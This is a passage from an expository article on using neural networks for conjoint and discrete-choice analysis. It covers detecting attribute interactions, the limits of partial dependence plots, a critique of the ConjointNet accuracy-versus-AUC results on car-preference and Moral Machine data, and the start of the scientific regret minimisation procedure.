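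The same units can make the effect of an attribute nonlinear when it enters the model as a single number. With the price $p$ in thousands of pounds, the term −0.1 × ReLU(p − 30) has no effect on utility up to £30,000 and lowers it steadily above that, which is a threshold. With an electric car's range $r$ in kilometres, the term 0.01 × (r − ReLU(r − 400)) raises utility with range up to 400 km and stays constant after that, which is saturation. If each price or range has its own column, though, the main-effects logit can already fit these shapes, and the hidden layers can improve on it only through interactions.

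People also rule out options that fail to meet any one of their requirements, which decision researchers call a conjunctive rule. *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) gives the example of someone who considers only homes that meet requirements on both rent and distance from work. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) contrasts conjunctive rules with additive utilities because additive utilities assume that enough of one feature can make up for a lack of another.

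An additive model can imitate a veto by giving the bad level a very large negative part-worth. However, the penalties then add up, so that a car with two fatal flaws ranks far below a car with one, and the other attributes still affect the choice between two unacceptable cars. A hidden unit can avoid both problems. Let $u$ be the sum of the part-worths of the other attributes, ranging from 0 to 3, and let $f$ be the number of requirements that the car fails. Then

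$$v = \text{ReLU}(5 + u - 10f)$$

gives every acceptable car a utility between 5 and 8 and every unacceptable car exactly 0. An acceptable car beats an unacceptable one with a probability of at least 0.993. It never reaches 1, because the logistic function never does, so this is only an approximation of a strict veto.

Early experiments suggest that networks can learn such patterns from choices. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020) reviews this work and reports that West and colleagues (1997) found networks consistently better than logit at predicting choices made by rules without trade-offs. Bentz and Merunka (2000) used artificial and real data to show that a network could detect interactions and thresholds. As Han and colleagues note, these studies show that networks can outperform a logit model that omits or misstates nonlinear effects. They don't show how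 the two compare when the analyst has specified those effects correctly.

### Why nobody has to list the interactions

In a standard logit model, the analyst must specify any interaction in advance, as *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) notes. To avoid choosing among interactions, the analyst can include every pair, as in *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022), where the model has a separate weight for every combination of two levels from different attributes. The analyst can also use the lasso, a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful terms to zero. But the lasso can select only from the terms the analyst has listed, as Tsang and colleagues point out. A full list for twenty yes-or-no attributes would have over a million interactions.

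With a network, the analyst chooses the number of layers and units, and training determines what each unit responds to. In the car example, suppose all the output weights start at zero, so that the network predicts 50% for every pair, and one hidden unit happens to respond only when a car has both sports suspension and a third row. Sports suspension wins more often than predicted between two-row cars and less often between three-row cars. In the additive model, these errors push the same part-worth in opposite directions and cancel out. But the hidden unit is active only for the car with both features, which loses more often than predicted to each of the cars with one feature. Both errors therefore push the unit's output weight down. Once that weight is negative, the errors no longer cancel for the two features' direct weights, which start to rise. With enough choices, training brings the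 direct weights to 1 each and the hidden unit's weight to −2.

In practice, many hidden units respond partly to the same combination, and according to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, gradient descent usually won't find tidy whole-number solutions like this one. Identifying the interactions in a trained network therefore takes extra work.

### Second differences

The simplest method is to ask the network for four scores. Take two levels of each attribute, hold everything else about the car fixed, and compute

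$$\Delta = v(1,1) - v(1,0) - v(0,1) + v(0,0)$$

For the car example, the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Sports suspension adds 1 to the utility of a two-row car and subtracts 1 from that of a three-row car, so its value falls by 2 when the third row is present. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines interactions using the same quantities, the effects of one factor with the others held fixed. The second difference is always zero in an additive model, while in the earlier gearbox example it is 0.6, the weight on the product column. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the second difference, so a network's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect it.

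The four numbers should be utilities rather than choice probabilities. Suppose two features each add 2 to a car's utility, with no interaction. Cars with neither, one or both features are chosen over a reference car of utility 0 with probabilities 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The second difference of these probabilities is −0.28, which looks like a strong negative interaction but arises only because the logistic curve flattens near 1.

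When there are more than two attributes, the second difference for a pair can depend on the values of the other attributes. For two of the yes-or-no attributes in the kidney survey, the other four have 54 possible combinations, so a network could give 54 different second differences. Their average describes the two-way interaction. If they vary a lot, the interaction probably depends on a third attribute, and the average alone would be misleading.

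Tsang and colleagues instead read interactions from the weights, which lets them rank combinations of any size without testing each one. For each unit in the first hidden layer, their method takes a kind of average of the weights on the attributes in a combination, one that is zero if any of those weights is zero. It multiplies this average by the unit's influence on the output and adds up the results across units. The method gives the one-unit network for the cars a strength of 2, which matches the second difference except for its sign. But it gives the textbook's two-unit network a strength of 3, although that network computes the same utilities, because it also counts the unit that only adds the features together. Tsang and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a small separate network for each attribute. These networks can capture effects that involve only one attribute, so the main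 network is less likely to do so.

An analyst can also use a flexible model only to find the interactions, then write them into a simpler model. Bentz and Merunka proposed using networks this way, and *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) does something similar with large pretrained models for tabular data. It passes the interactions to models that allow only a few of them to stay readable. On a set of regression tasks with one interaction allowed, the method's average rank by prediction error was 1.8, compared with 3.6 for FAST and 6.7 for RuleFit, two older selection methods.

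### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows the average effect of an attribute across all the options in the data. To compute it for sports suspension, the analyst takes every car in the survey, changes its suspension to sports, runs it through the network and averages the scores. Repeating this with standard suspension gives the comparison. In symbols,

$$\text{PD}_j(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\big(a,\ x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

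where $a$ is the level of attribute $j$ and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other attributes of car $i$. If the model is additive in that attribute, the plot recovers its part-worths up to a constant, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, explain. Choice modellers often apply the method to probabilities instead of utilities. *Incorporating Domain Knowledge in Deep Neural Networks for Discrete Choice Models* (2023) describes it as a way to estimate how sensitive choices are to an attribute.

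The average score for the four cars is 0.5 with either standard or sports suspension, so the plot is flat even though the suspension changes the utility of every car. Xin and colleagues list this as a known limitation of the method, because a flat line can mean either that an attribute has no effect or that opposite effects cancel out. Drawing a separate line for each car would show one line going up and another going down. A plot of two attributes at once, which *VINE* (2019) describes as a heatmap or contour plot, would reproduce the original table of utilities.

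Correlated attributes cause a different problem, because changing one while holding the others fixed can create cars that rarely appear in the data. As *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) points out, predictions for these cars depend mostly on how the learning method extrapolates.

Suppose the survey never shows a car with both sports suspension and a third row. The additive formula $x_1 + x_2$ and the network with the hidden unit then both fit the three remaining cars perfectly. The second difference is 0 for the additive formula and −2 for the network, but the survey answers can't be used to determine which is correct. Partial dependence obscures this problem because it reports an average. If the three cars appear equally often, the partial dependence estimate for sports suspension is 1.00 under the additive formula and 0.33 under the network, even though both make identical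 predictions for every pair in the survey.

Xin and colleagues exploited this weakness. They trained a classifier to recognise unrealistic combinations, then built a model that gave its normal predictions for realistic cases and made-up ones for the rest. Choosing the made-up predictions carefully let them give the partial dependence plot almost any shape. On car insurance and criminal justice data, they made discriminatory models look neutral while keeping nearly all the original predictions. A conjoint analyst's network could produce a misleading plot in the same way by accident.

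*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) advises analysts to check for dependence between attributes first and to interpret dependent attributes together. It also suggests accumulated local effects, an alternative plot for dependent data, but warns that these plots can look odd even for simple linear models with interactions. In a conjoint survey, the researcher can check more directly, because they know which combinations respondents saw. A second difference is reliable only if respondents saw all four of its combinations reasonably often.

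### Earlier tests for hidden interactions

Even surveys that draw levels at random often exclude some combinations. In a survey by Hainmueller and Hopkins (2015), 1,396 US citizens each compared five pairs of hypothetical immigrants described by nine attributes. Immigrants described as doctors always had at least two years of college, and those escaping persecution always came from Iraq, Sudan or Somalia.

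Hainmueller and Hopkins reported average marginal component effects, the usual measure in political science. Each effect is the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over the other attributes and over respondents. Like partial dependence, this average can hide opposite effects. The researchers found no significant average difference between immigrants from Mexico and those from Europe, and concluded there was little evidence of a penalty specific to Mexicans.

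In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) asked whether the country mattered in any way, including through interactions. Their test relies on the survey's random assignment of countries. The computer redraws the Mexican and European origins many times according to the survey's own rules, leaving the answers and everything else unchanged. Each time, it fits a flexible model and adds up the squared effects that involve those countries. If the difference between Mexico and Europe didn't matter, the total from the real data should look like the totals from the redrawn data. The resulting p-value is valid whatever model the analyst uses, although a poor model makes real effects harder to detect.

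Their flexible model was HierNet, a lasso logistic regression with all two-way interactions rather than a neural network. It gave a p-value of 0.042, against 0.27 for the usual test of average effects. With main effects only, the p-value was 0.082, so the interactions contributed something, but the evidence was not overwhelming. Adding a measure of how much respondents favoured their own ethnic group lowered the p-value to 0.019, even though this measure was available for only 1,135 respondents.

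Ham and colleagues also reanalysed a survey in which 1,583 people chose between candidates for Congress. The original study found no significant effect of the candidate's gender. The new test gave a p-value of about 0.03, compared with about 0.9 for the average effect and 0.40 for a regression that included the interaction between gender and party. The two largest interactions it detected were three-way, combining the candidate's gender, the candidate's party and either the respondent's party or their interest in politics.

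In simulations with 3,000 respondents, the new test detected a real effect about 20 percentage points more often than the usual one when interactions accounted for about 30% of the variance, and about 3 points less often when there were no interactions. But HierNet's penalty limits the size of an interaction based on the size of the main effects, so it works against patterns like the one in the car example, where the average effects are zero.

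### Subgroups and contexts

A small p-value from this test shows that an attribute matters somewhere, but doesn't give the size or direction of its effect. In *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the effects themselves from a neural network. They looked at how the value of an attribute level changes with the respondent's subgroup or the context, such as the question's wording.

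Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. The design followed the immigration research, with nine attributes that had 50 levels in total, plus five contexts. Setting the baseline levels to zero left 41 main effects and 164 interactions between a level and a context. The researchers then set between 50% and 95% of these effects to zero and drew the others at random between −1 and 1, leaving out values close to zero. In each run, 2,000 simulated respondents judged eight pairs each. They picked the profile with the higher score, except that the computer flipped about 15% of the choices to imitate careless answers. The researchers tested ten combinations of settings, with 15 runs of each.

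The method, DiPCE, subtracts one profile's row of zeros and ones from the other's and feeds the result into a network together with the context. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, or roughly 15,000 weights. To measure an interaction, DiPCE compares the network's average prediction for a level across all contexts with its average when one context is left out. For example, if a profile with a certain level wins with an average probability of 0.56 overall and 0.54 without context 3, the gap is 0.02. Since each context makes up a fifth of the data, dividing by 0.2 gives an interaction of 0.10. DiPCE repeats this on resampled data and reports an effect only if the 95% interval excludes zero.

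Wang and colleagues compared DiPCE with HierNet, LassoPlus (a Bayesian relative of the lasso), and ordinary linear regression. They ran the regression with no correction for multiple testing, with the strict Bonferroni correction, and with the milder adaptive shrinkage correction. The table ranks the six methods from 1 (fewest errors) to 6. A false positive is a reported effect that doesn't exist or has the wrong sign, and a false negative is a missed effect. The interaction columns cover runs with 50% to 80% of the interactions set to zero, and the main-effect columns cover runs with half of the main effects set to zero.

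| Method | Interactions: false positives | Interactions: false negatives | Main effects: false positives | Main effects: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiPCE (network) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| HierNet | 4 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| LassoPlus | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Regression, Bonferroni | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Regression, adaptive shrinkage | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Regression, uncorrected | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The network was a reasonable compromise between detecting false interactions and missing real ones, and it had lower rates of both errors than HierNet. Plain regression with a Bonferroni correction was also a reasonable compromise. Every method missed more of the real interactions when 95% of the interactions were zero.

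The network did worse on false positives for main effects. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it derives each main effect from its estimates of the interactions. Their algorithm's arithmetic suggests a more specific reason. With five equally common contexts, its corrections for the contexts add up to zero, so its "main effect" is the average effect across contexts. A level that mattered in only one context would have a true main effect of zero in the simulation but get a non-zero estimate.

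On held-out choices, DiPCE and HierNet both predicted more than 70% correctly in most settings, while LassoPlus predicted 60% to 70%. HierNet was slightly more accurate than DiPCE when more of the effects were zero. This is a fairly good result for DiPCE, the neural network, because the analysts had specified which kind of interaction HierNet and LassoPlus should look for. In a separate comparison, DiPCE's test accuracy was above 85%, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the network recovered the true preferences despite the errors. That result is harder to believe, because no model can predict random flips, so accuracy on answers that include them shouldn't exceed 85% except by luck. Perhaps the test answers had no flips, or information from the test answers leaked into training.

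The simulation contained no interactions between attributes, and DiPCE would have trouble capturing them. DiPCE subtracts one car's attributes from the other's, so if both cars have a third row of seats, the network receives a zero for the seats, just as it would if neither had one. The network would therefore receive the same input for the pair in which sports suspension wins 73% of the time and the pair in which it wins 27% of the time, and could do no better than predict 50% for both. A twin network avoids this by scoring each complete car before subtracting the scores.

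## What did ConjointNet find when tested against conjoint analysis?

Wang and colleagues could check their network against the true effects because they had simulated the respondents. Nobody knows the true utilities of real people, so researchers compare models by how well they predict held-out choices. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested their ConjointNet models this way on two public datasets, one about self-driving car dilemmas and one about car preferences. On each dataset, the models' accuracy was seven percentage points higher than that of a traditional additive conjoint model. On the car preference data, however, AUC was almost the same, so it is doubtful that the network had learned better utilities there.

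### The two designs

One ConjointNet design starts with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The encoder turns an option's row of zeros and ones into a list of numbers, or code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the row from that code. Training the autoencoder requires only the options, so a researcher can do it before looking at any choices.

Zhang and colleagues then dropped the decoder, ran both options through the encoder, and joined the two codes into one input for a classification network with two fully connected layers. They trained this network on people's choices. During this training, the researcher can freeze the encoder or train it on the choices too.

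The researchers also tried a variational autoencoder, which represents each option as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. They expected it to work better on new cases, but the plain autoencoder reconstructed unseen dilemmas more accurately. They suggest that the variational version may have overfitted because the data were simple and the code was large.

This kind of pretraining is most useful when there are many options but few recorded choices. It probably helps less in a survey that draws every attribute level independently, because an option's gearbox then doesn't help predict its engine, and any shorter code loses information. The Moral Machine data leaves more room for compression because each side of a dilemma has at most five characters, so most of the character counts are zero.

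The other design is a residual model, which keeps the additive utility and adds a learned term to it:

$$v(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij} + g(x)$$

Here $g$ is a small network with a hidden layer. If $g$ is zero, the model is the main-effects logit. The earlier formula for sports suspension and a third row of seats has this form, with $x_1 + x_2$ as the additive part and the hidden unit as $g$. Because $g$ can also capture additive effects, the weights $w_{ij}$ are not necessarily part-worths that an analyst can report.

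Zhang and colleagues used the autoencoder model on the dilemmas and the residual model on the cars, so a difference between the two results could come from the model design as well as from the data.

### The data

In the Moral Machine data, the two options are the two groups that the self-driving car could spare. Zhang and colleagues prepared the data as Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) did in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. The attributes have levels from 0 to 5, and for the autoencoder each level gets its own column of zeros and ones. Nobody designed these dilemmas as a conjoint survey. Zhang and colleagues count this in favour of their method, since it has to work outside carefully planned surveys.

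The car choices come from Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The data's web page, *Car Preference Dataset*, describes two experiments. The first had 60 respondents and ten cars. Each respondent was supposed to judge all 45 possible pairs, but some skipped questions. The second had 20 cars and split their 190 pairs into five sets of 38. Each respondent received one set.

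The researchers also asked about education, age, gender and region, and repeated some pairs in reverse order to catch people answering at random. They let later users of the data decide whom to exclude.

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, worked out an overall ranking of the ten cars in the first experiment. They gave each car its own utility, with no reference to its attributes, and fitted these utilities once with a logistic curve and once with a normal curve. They also tried simply counting wins. All three methods produced the same order:

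| Rank | Body | Gearbox | Engine | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUV | Automatic | 3.5 L | Hybrid |
| 2 | SUV | Automatic | 4.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 3 | Sedan | Automatic | 5.5 L | Hybrid |
| 4 | SUV | Automatic | 2.5 L | Hybrid |
| 5 | Sedan | Automatic | 3.5 L | Hybrid |
| 6 | Sedan | Automatic | 3.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 7 | SUV | Manual | 3.5 L | Non-hybrid |
| 8 | SUV | Manual | 2.5 L | Non-hybrid |
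| 9 | Sedan | Manual | 6.2 L | Non-hybrid |
| 10 | Sedan | Manual | 4.5 L | Non-hybrid |

All six automatics rank above all four manuals. With a pattern this plain, an additive model should do fairly well.

### The results

| Data | Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Additive conjoint model | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Moral Machine | ConjointNet (autoencoder) | 0.789 | 0.850 |
| Cars | Additive conjoint model | 0.618 | 0.659 |
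| Cars | ConjointNet (residual) | 0.688 | 0.661 |

On the Moral Machine data, both scores rose by seven points. An AUC of 0.779 means that the additive model ranked 22% of the pairs of positive and negative cases in the wrong order. The network cut this to 15%. Moving the cutoff can't produce such a gain, so the network must be better at telling which choices were more likely. However, this is an improvement on only one baseline. Its two scores match those of the simplest model in the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, and stronger linear models exist for the same data. This ConjointNet is also a concatenation network, so it doesn't give either group its own utility.

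The car result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say the similar AUCs mean the two models perform comparably across all cutoffs, and that a suitable cutoff gives much higher accuracy. If so, the additive model might also have improved with a better cutoff.

### How accuracy can rise without AUC

Leaning slightly more towards the left-hand car can move predictions across the cutoff without changing their order. Suppose two models give these probabilities that the respondent picks the left-hand car:

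| Respondent picked | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Left | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Right | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Model 2 adds 0.06 to each of model 1's probabilities. With a cutoff of 0.5, model 1 gets two of the four choices right and model 2 gets three. Both models have an AUC of 0.75, because each puts three of the four comparisons between a left pick and a right pick in the correct order. Lowering model 1's cutoff to 0.44 would give it the same 75% accuracy as model 2.

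If something like this happened on the car data, it would not be evidence of better utilities. Raising every probability for the left-hand car only corrects for how often that car is chosen, so an analyst would learn nothing more from the model about gearboxes or engines.

How often that happens depends on how the analyst arranges the data. The published file lists the preferred car first in every record, so anyone training a classifier has to reorder the pairs. Shuffling them at random would put the preferred car on each side about half the time. Sorting each pair by the cars' ID numbers would make the split uneven, because Xu and colleagues rank the higher-numbered car above the other in 31 of the 45 pairs. A model could then gain accuracy just by predicting the right-hand car more often.

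The same scores could also arise if the models' ROC curves cross. For example, two models might each rank the same six choices from the highest predicted probability of a left pick to the lowest. If the respondents' actual picks, in that order, are left, right, left, right, left, right for the first model and left, left, right, right, right, left for the second, both models have an AUC of 0.67. But the best cutoff classifies only four of the six choices correctly for the first model and five for the second, whose one error is a left pick ranked last.

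Crossing curves would mean that the network's utilities had really changed, improving some comparisons and worsening others. Whether the change helped would depend on which comparisons the analyst cares about. A car company choosing between two closely matched designs might benefit, while one forecasting how strongly buyers prefer its best model might not.

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, found a similar divergence for models that predict whether generated text is faithful to its source. AUC made the models look more accurate than they would be in use, and their ranking changed when Opitz measured accuracy more realistically. So accuracy matters, and a high AUC alone doesn't guarantee it. But if a model has a good AUC and a poor cutoff, the solution is to choose a better cutoff on separate data, and a fair comparison has to do this for both models.

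### How unusual the car scores are

A rough calculation shows how far the car result departs from the usual relationship between accuracy and AUC. The margin is the model's score for the car the respondent picked minus its score for the other car. It is positive when the prediction is correct, so accuracy is the share of positive margins.

Now suppose that the model is antisymmetric and that each car is equally likely to be on the left or the right. When the respondent picks the left-hand car, the score difference between left and right is the margin, $m_1$. When they pick the right-hand car, it is minus the margin, $-m_2$. The left pick has the higher score if $m_1 > -m_2$, that is, if $m_1 + m_2 > 0$. AUC is therefore the chance that two randomly drawn margins have a positive sum. If the margins follow a normal curve, adding two of them doubles the mean but multiplies the spread by only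 $\sqrt{2}$, which gives

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, an accuracy of 0.719 puts the mean margin 0.58 standard deviations above zero. The mean of the sum is then 0.82 standard deviations above zero, and the AUC should be 0.79.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC from the formula | Actual AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
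| Moral Machine, additive | 0.719 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Moral Machine, ConjointNet | 0.789 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Cars, additive | 0.618 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Cars, ConjointNet | 0.688 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The formula comes within about 0.02 for three of the models, even though its assumptions hold only approximately. It is off by 0.10 for the residual network on the car data.

If that network really is antisymmetric and the sides are balanced, its scores imply that a randomly chosen correct prediction would have a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one only 44% of the time, compared with 59% for the additive model. Its mistakes would tend to have more extreme probabilities than its correct predictions. That would be a bad sign for utilities, because analysts also need the sizes of the differences. If the sides are not balanced, or the network favours one of them, the simpler explanation for the scores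 is a shift across the cutoff. ROC curves or held-out log loss would help to separate the two explanations.

### What ten cars can show

Interactions would be hard to detect in the first car experiment even with a perfectly balanced test. A utility function shared by all respondents assigns each of the ten cars a score. Only the differences between scores matter, so there are nine free numbers. The model of Xu and colleagues, with one free utility per car, already uses all nine, so no shared utility function can fit the choices better, however many hidden units it has.

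The main-effects logit gets close to this limit. If each level has its own column, the model has seven part-worths, one each for body type, gearbox and fuel, and four for engine size. That leaves two numbers for interactions.

One of the two numbers concerns four SUVs. In an additive model, replacing a manual non-hybrid with an automatic hybrid must change utility by the same amount whether the engine is 2.5 or 3.5 litres. Real buyers might break this rule, and a network could then fit their choices better than an additive model. But the gearbox and the fuel change together in these cars, so nobody could tell which one interacts with the engine. The other number involves a similar condition that ties the two 4.5-litre cars to the 3.5-litre ones. The survey can't directly reveal an interaction between gearbox and fuel because it has no manual hybrids.

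Seven points would be a large gain from two more free numbers. Suppose 60% of respondents prefer the same car in a pair, and the additive model predicts the other car. A network that predicted the majority's choice would be right 60% of the time on that pair instead of 40%, which would add 0.44 points to its accuracy over all 45 pairs. To gain seven points, it would have to correct 16 such pairs, or six or seven if the majorities were 75%. This is possible, but only if the additive model, which has seven of the nine free numbers, predicted the less popular car in many pairs.

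If the analyst enters engine size as a number of litres, the additive model has only four weights and can't represent a preference for 3.5 litres over both 2.5 and 6.2. The network could learn such a preference and predict choices better, but the additive model would achieve the same gain if each engine size had its own column.

The second experiment leaves more room for interactions between attributes. Its 20 cars have 19 free utility differences, and its five attributes need nine part-worths, so up to ten numbers remain for interactions. That is still far too few to estimate all 29 two-way interactions.

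### The respondents' traits

The gain might also come from information about respondents. Traits such as age cancel out of the additive model but not out of a network. If both models receive the same traits, the network might therefore be more accurate only because tastes differ between people, not because two attributes of a car interact. A logit that includes products of traits and attribute levels could also capture such differences.

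With so few people, a respondent's traits can also be almost enough to identify them. The survey's answers on education, age, gender and region allow 96 combinations, not counting people who declined to answer, and there were only 60 respondents. A network could learn one person's preferences from their answers in the training data and use them to predict that person's answers in the test data. It would look better than a model that pools everyone, but the advantage would disappear with new respondents.

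### The split and the margin of error

In the first car experiment, if Zhang and colleagues drew their 70/30 split at random, each pair would have about 42 answers in the training data and 18 in the test data. Both sets would then contain the same 45 questions, so a model could do well on the test by memorising which car usually wins each pair.

The researchers also concluded that the network had not overfitted, because raising the number of hidden units from 16 to 64 increased accuracy by more than two points on both the training and the test data. But memorising the pairs would produce the same pattern. A useful benchmark would be a lookup table that predicts the majority answer to each pair and ignores the attributes. If the network did no better than this table, its accuracy would be no evidence that it had learned how people value gearboxes or engines. Holding out entire cars would be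 a stricter test, although a very small one with ten cars.

The repeated control questions are a further complication because, if an analyst leaves them in, a random split can put a person's answer to a question in the training data and their answer to its mirror image in the test data.

Zhang and colleagues give each score as a single number, with no margin of error. If all 60 respondents had answered all 45 questions, there would be 2,700 choices, with about 810 in the test set, and a seven-point gap would be about 57 choices. These choices aren't independent, because the same 60 people answered the same 45 questions. If they were, an accuracy near 65% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a seven-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Repeating the split many times, or resampling whole respondents, would give a more realistic range.

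They also don't show which interactions the networks found. The abstract mentions insights into non-linear feature interactions, but the conclusion leaves methods for presenting and visualising them to future work. A table of second differences for a few pairs of attributes would have given some direct evidence. Without it, the only evidence for interactions is the scores, which are ambiguous on the car data.

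### What others found with the same cars

Abbasnejad and colleagues aimed instead to find groups of people with similar tastes. They used Gaussian processes, flexible models that give similar utilities to similar cars without assuming that a car's utility is the sum of separate values for its attributes. Abbasnejad's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning* (2017), has a chapter based on the 2013 paper and reports results for ten cars, with a split of 60% for training and 40% for testing. A model of all the respondents together, which also used their traits and ID numbers, predicted 64.00% of the choices correctly, plus or minus 8.94 points. A version that sorted respondents into communities reached 64.17%, plus or minus 6.97, and made predictions about nine times faster.

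These models could represent interactions and personal tastes, yet their accuracy was only about two points above the 61.8% of ConjointNet's additive baseline. The comparison is rough because the data splits differed, and the treatment of control questions may have too. Each margin of error is also larger than ConjointNet's gain over its baseline, although the difference between two models tested on the same choices usually varies less than these margins suggest.

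The community model found seven groups. One most often chose SUVs, automatics, 4.5-litre engines and non-hybrids, while another most often chose sedans, manuals, 2.5-litre engines and hybrids. People's tastes therefore seem to vary, as the argument about traits requires. But six of the seven groups appeared to prefer non-hybrids, even though the four hybrids all ranked in the top five overall. Perhaps this is because Abbasnejad counted how often each group chose each level, and six of the ten cars were non-hybrids.

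Peters, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2018), in *A scalable preference model for autonomous decision-making*, tested whether modelling these differences improves predictions. Their version of the data had 53 respondents and 2,362 choices. They compared models over 20 random splits and reported 90% intervals. A Gaussian process with a single function for everyone did well, and models that allowed for personal tastes were not significantly better. Peters and colleagues concluded that the car problem was fairly simple. On a dataset about political parties, however, the single function predicted poorly and the personalised models improved substantially with more data.

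Their result makes it less likely that personal tastes explain ConjointNet's seven-point advantage, and interactions are also unlikely to explain it because there were so few cars. It seems more plausible that the advantage came from predictions shifting across the cutoff, or from a baseline that treated engine size as a plain number. Of these two, only the shift would readily explain why AUC did not change.

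## Does the neural advantage survive a better choice model?

On the Moral Machine data, ConjointNet beat the additive model by seven points on both accuracy and AUC. But the additive model seems to have left out two facts that the network had: whether saving a group required the car to swerve, and whether the group was crossing illegally. In earlier work at Princeton, adding these two facts to a choice model cut a neural network's lead in accuracy from about five points to about one, and further additions removed the rest.

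### The dilemmas

The data come from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which used a website to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five characters from a list of 20, which included a man, a girl, a female doctor, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

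A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 included two for each of six comparisons: humans against pets, young against old, women against men, fit against large, high against low social status, and more lives against fewer. The site also randomised which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

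Awad and colleagues analysed the answers with conjoint methods. Being young instead of elderly raised a group's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points on average, while staying on course was only 6 points more popular than swerving. The visitors were volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties, so these averages may not hold for the general public, but that matters less for comparing models on the same answers.

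In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used the 12,478,340 choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2020), used 15,226,477 choices. Both papers compare additive choice models with a concatenation network that has 42 inputs: 20 character counts for each side, the side the car is heading for, and the crossing signal. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units, or about 3,500 weights.

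The researchers trained every model on 80% of the data and tested it on the other 20%. In the 2020 study, they split the data by dilemma, so that all the answers to one dilemma were in either the training set or the test set. A network therefore couldn't score well by memorising how people had answered a particular dilemma, as it could with the ten cars.

### Two missing attributes

The simplest choice model in the 2020 comparison is a main-effects logit that adds up the values of the characters on each side, so two girls are worth twice as much as one. The next model subtracts one penalty if saving a group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. The researchers then added more features in four rounds. The last two columns of the table give the network's lead in percentage points.

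| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Lead in accuracy | Lead in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed character values | 0.719 | 0.779 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Plus swerving and illegal crossing | 0.756 | 0.814 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Plus features from round 1 | 0.760 | 0.823 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Plus features from round 2 | 0.764 | 0.825 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Plus features from round 3 | 0.764 | 0.829 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus features from round 4 | 0.768 | 0.830 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
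| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 | | |

Adding penalties for swerving and illegal crossing closed three quarters of the gap in accuracy and two thirds of the gap in AUC. Both are attributes of an option rather than interactions, so the model that includes them is still a main-effects logit, with 22 weights. Most of the network's initial advantage therefore came from information that the simplest model lacked, not from combinations that an additive model can't represent.

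The first row matches ConjointNet's conjoint baseline to three decimals. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they fitted that baseline or took the scores from the earlier paper, but either way a logit with the two penalties should have scored about 0.756. Their network did receive the crossing signal. ConjointNet's lead in accuracy falls from 7.0 points to 3.3 against the stronger logit and to 2.1 against the final choice model. Its lead in AUC falls from 7.1 points to 3.6 and then 2.0. These figures are approximate because the two teams used different test sets.

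The pattern was the same in the 2019 study. Accuracy was 0.732 for summed values, 0.763 for the model with the two penalties, and 0.774 for the network. Adding six more features raised the choice model's accuracy to 0.771.

Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, reached a similar conclusion using simulated Moral Machine participants, whose decision rules they knew. Their deep network outperformed a hierarchical Bayesian model when that model's assumptions didn't match how the participants decided.

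### Correcting the model against the network

An analyst who wants to know what a choice model lacks would normally look at its largest errors. With millions of choices, many of the largest errors come from odd data instead of a missing feature. Agrawal and his co-authors proposed comparing the choice model with the network's predictions instead, which they call scientific regret minimisation. "Regret" here means an error that the model could have avoided. The procedure runs as follows:

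1. Fit the choice model and train a network on the same choices.
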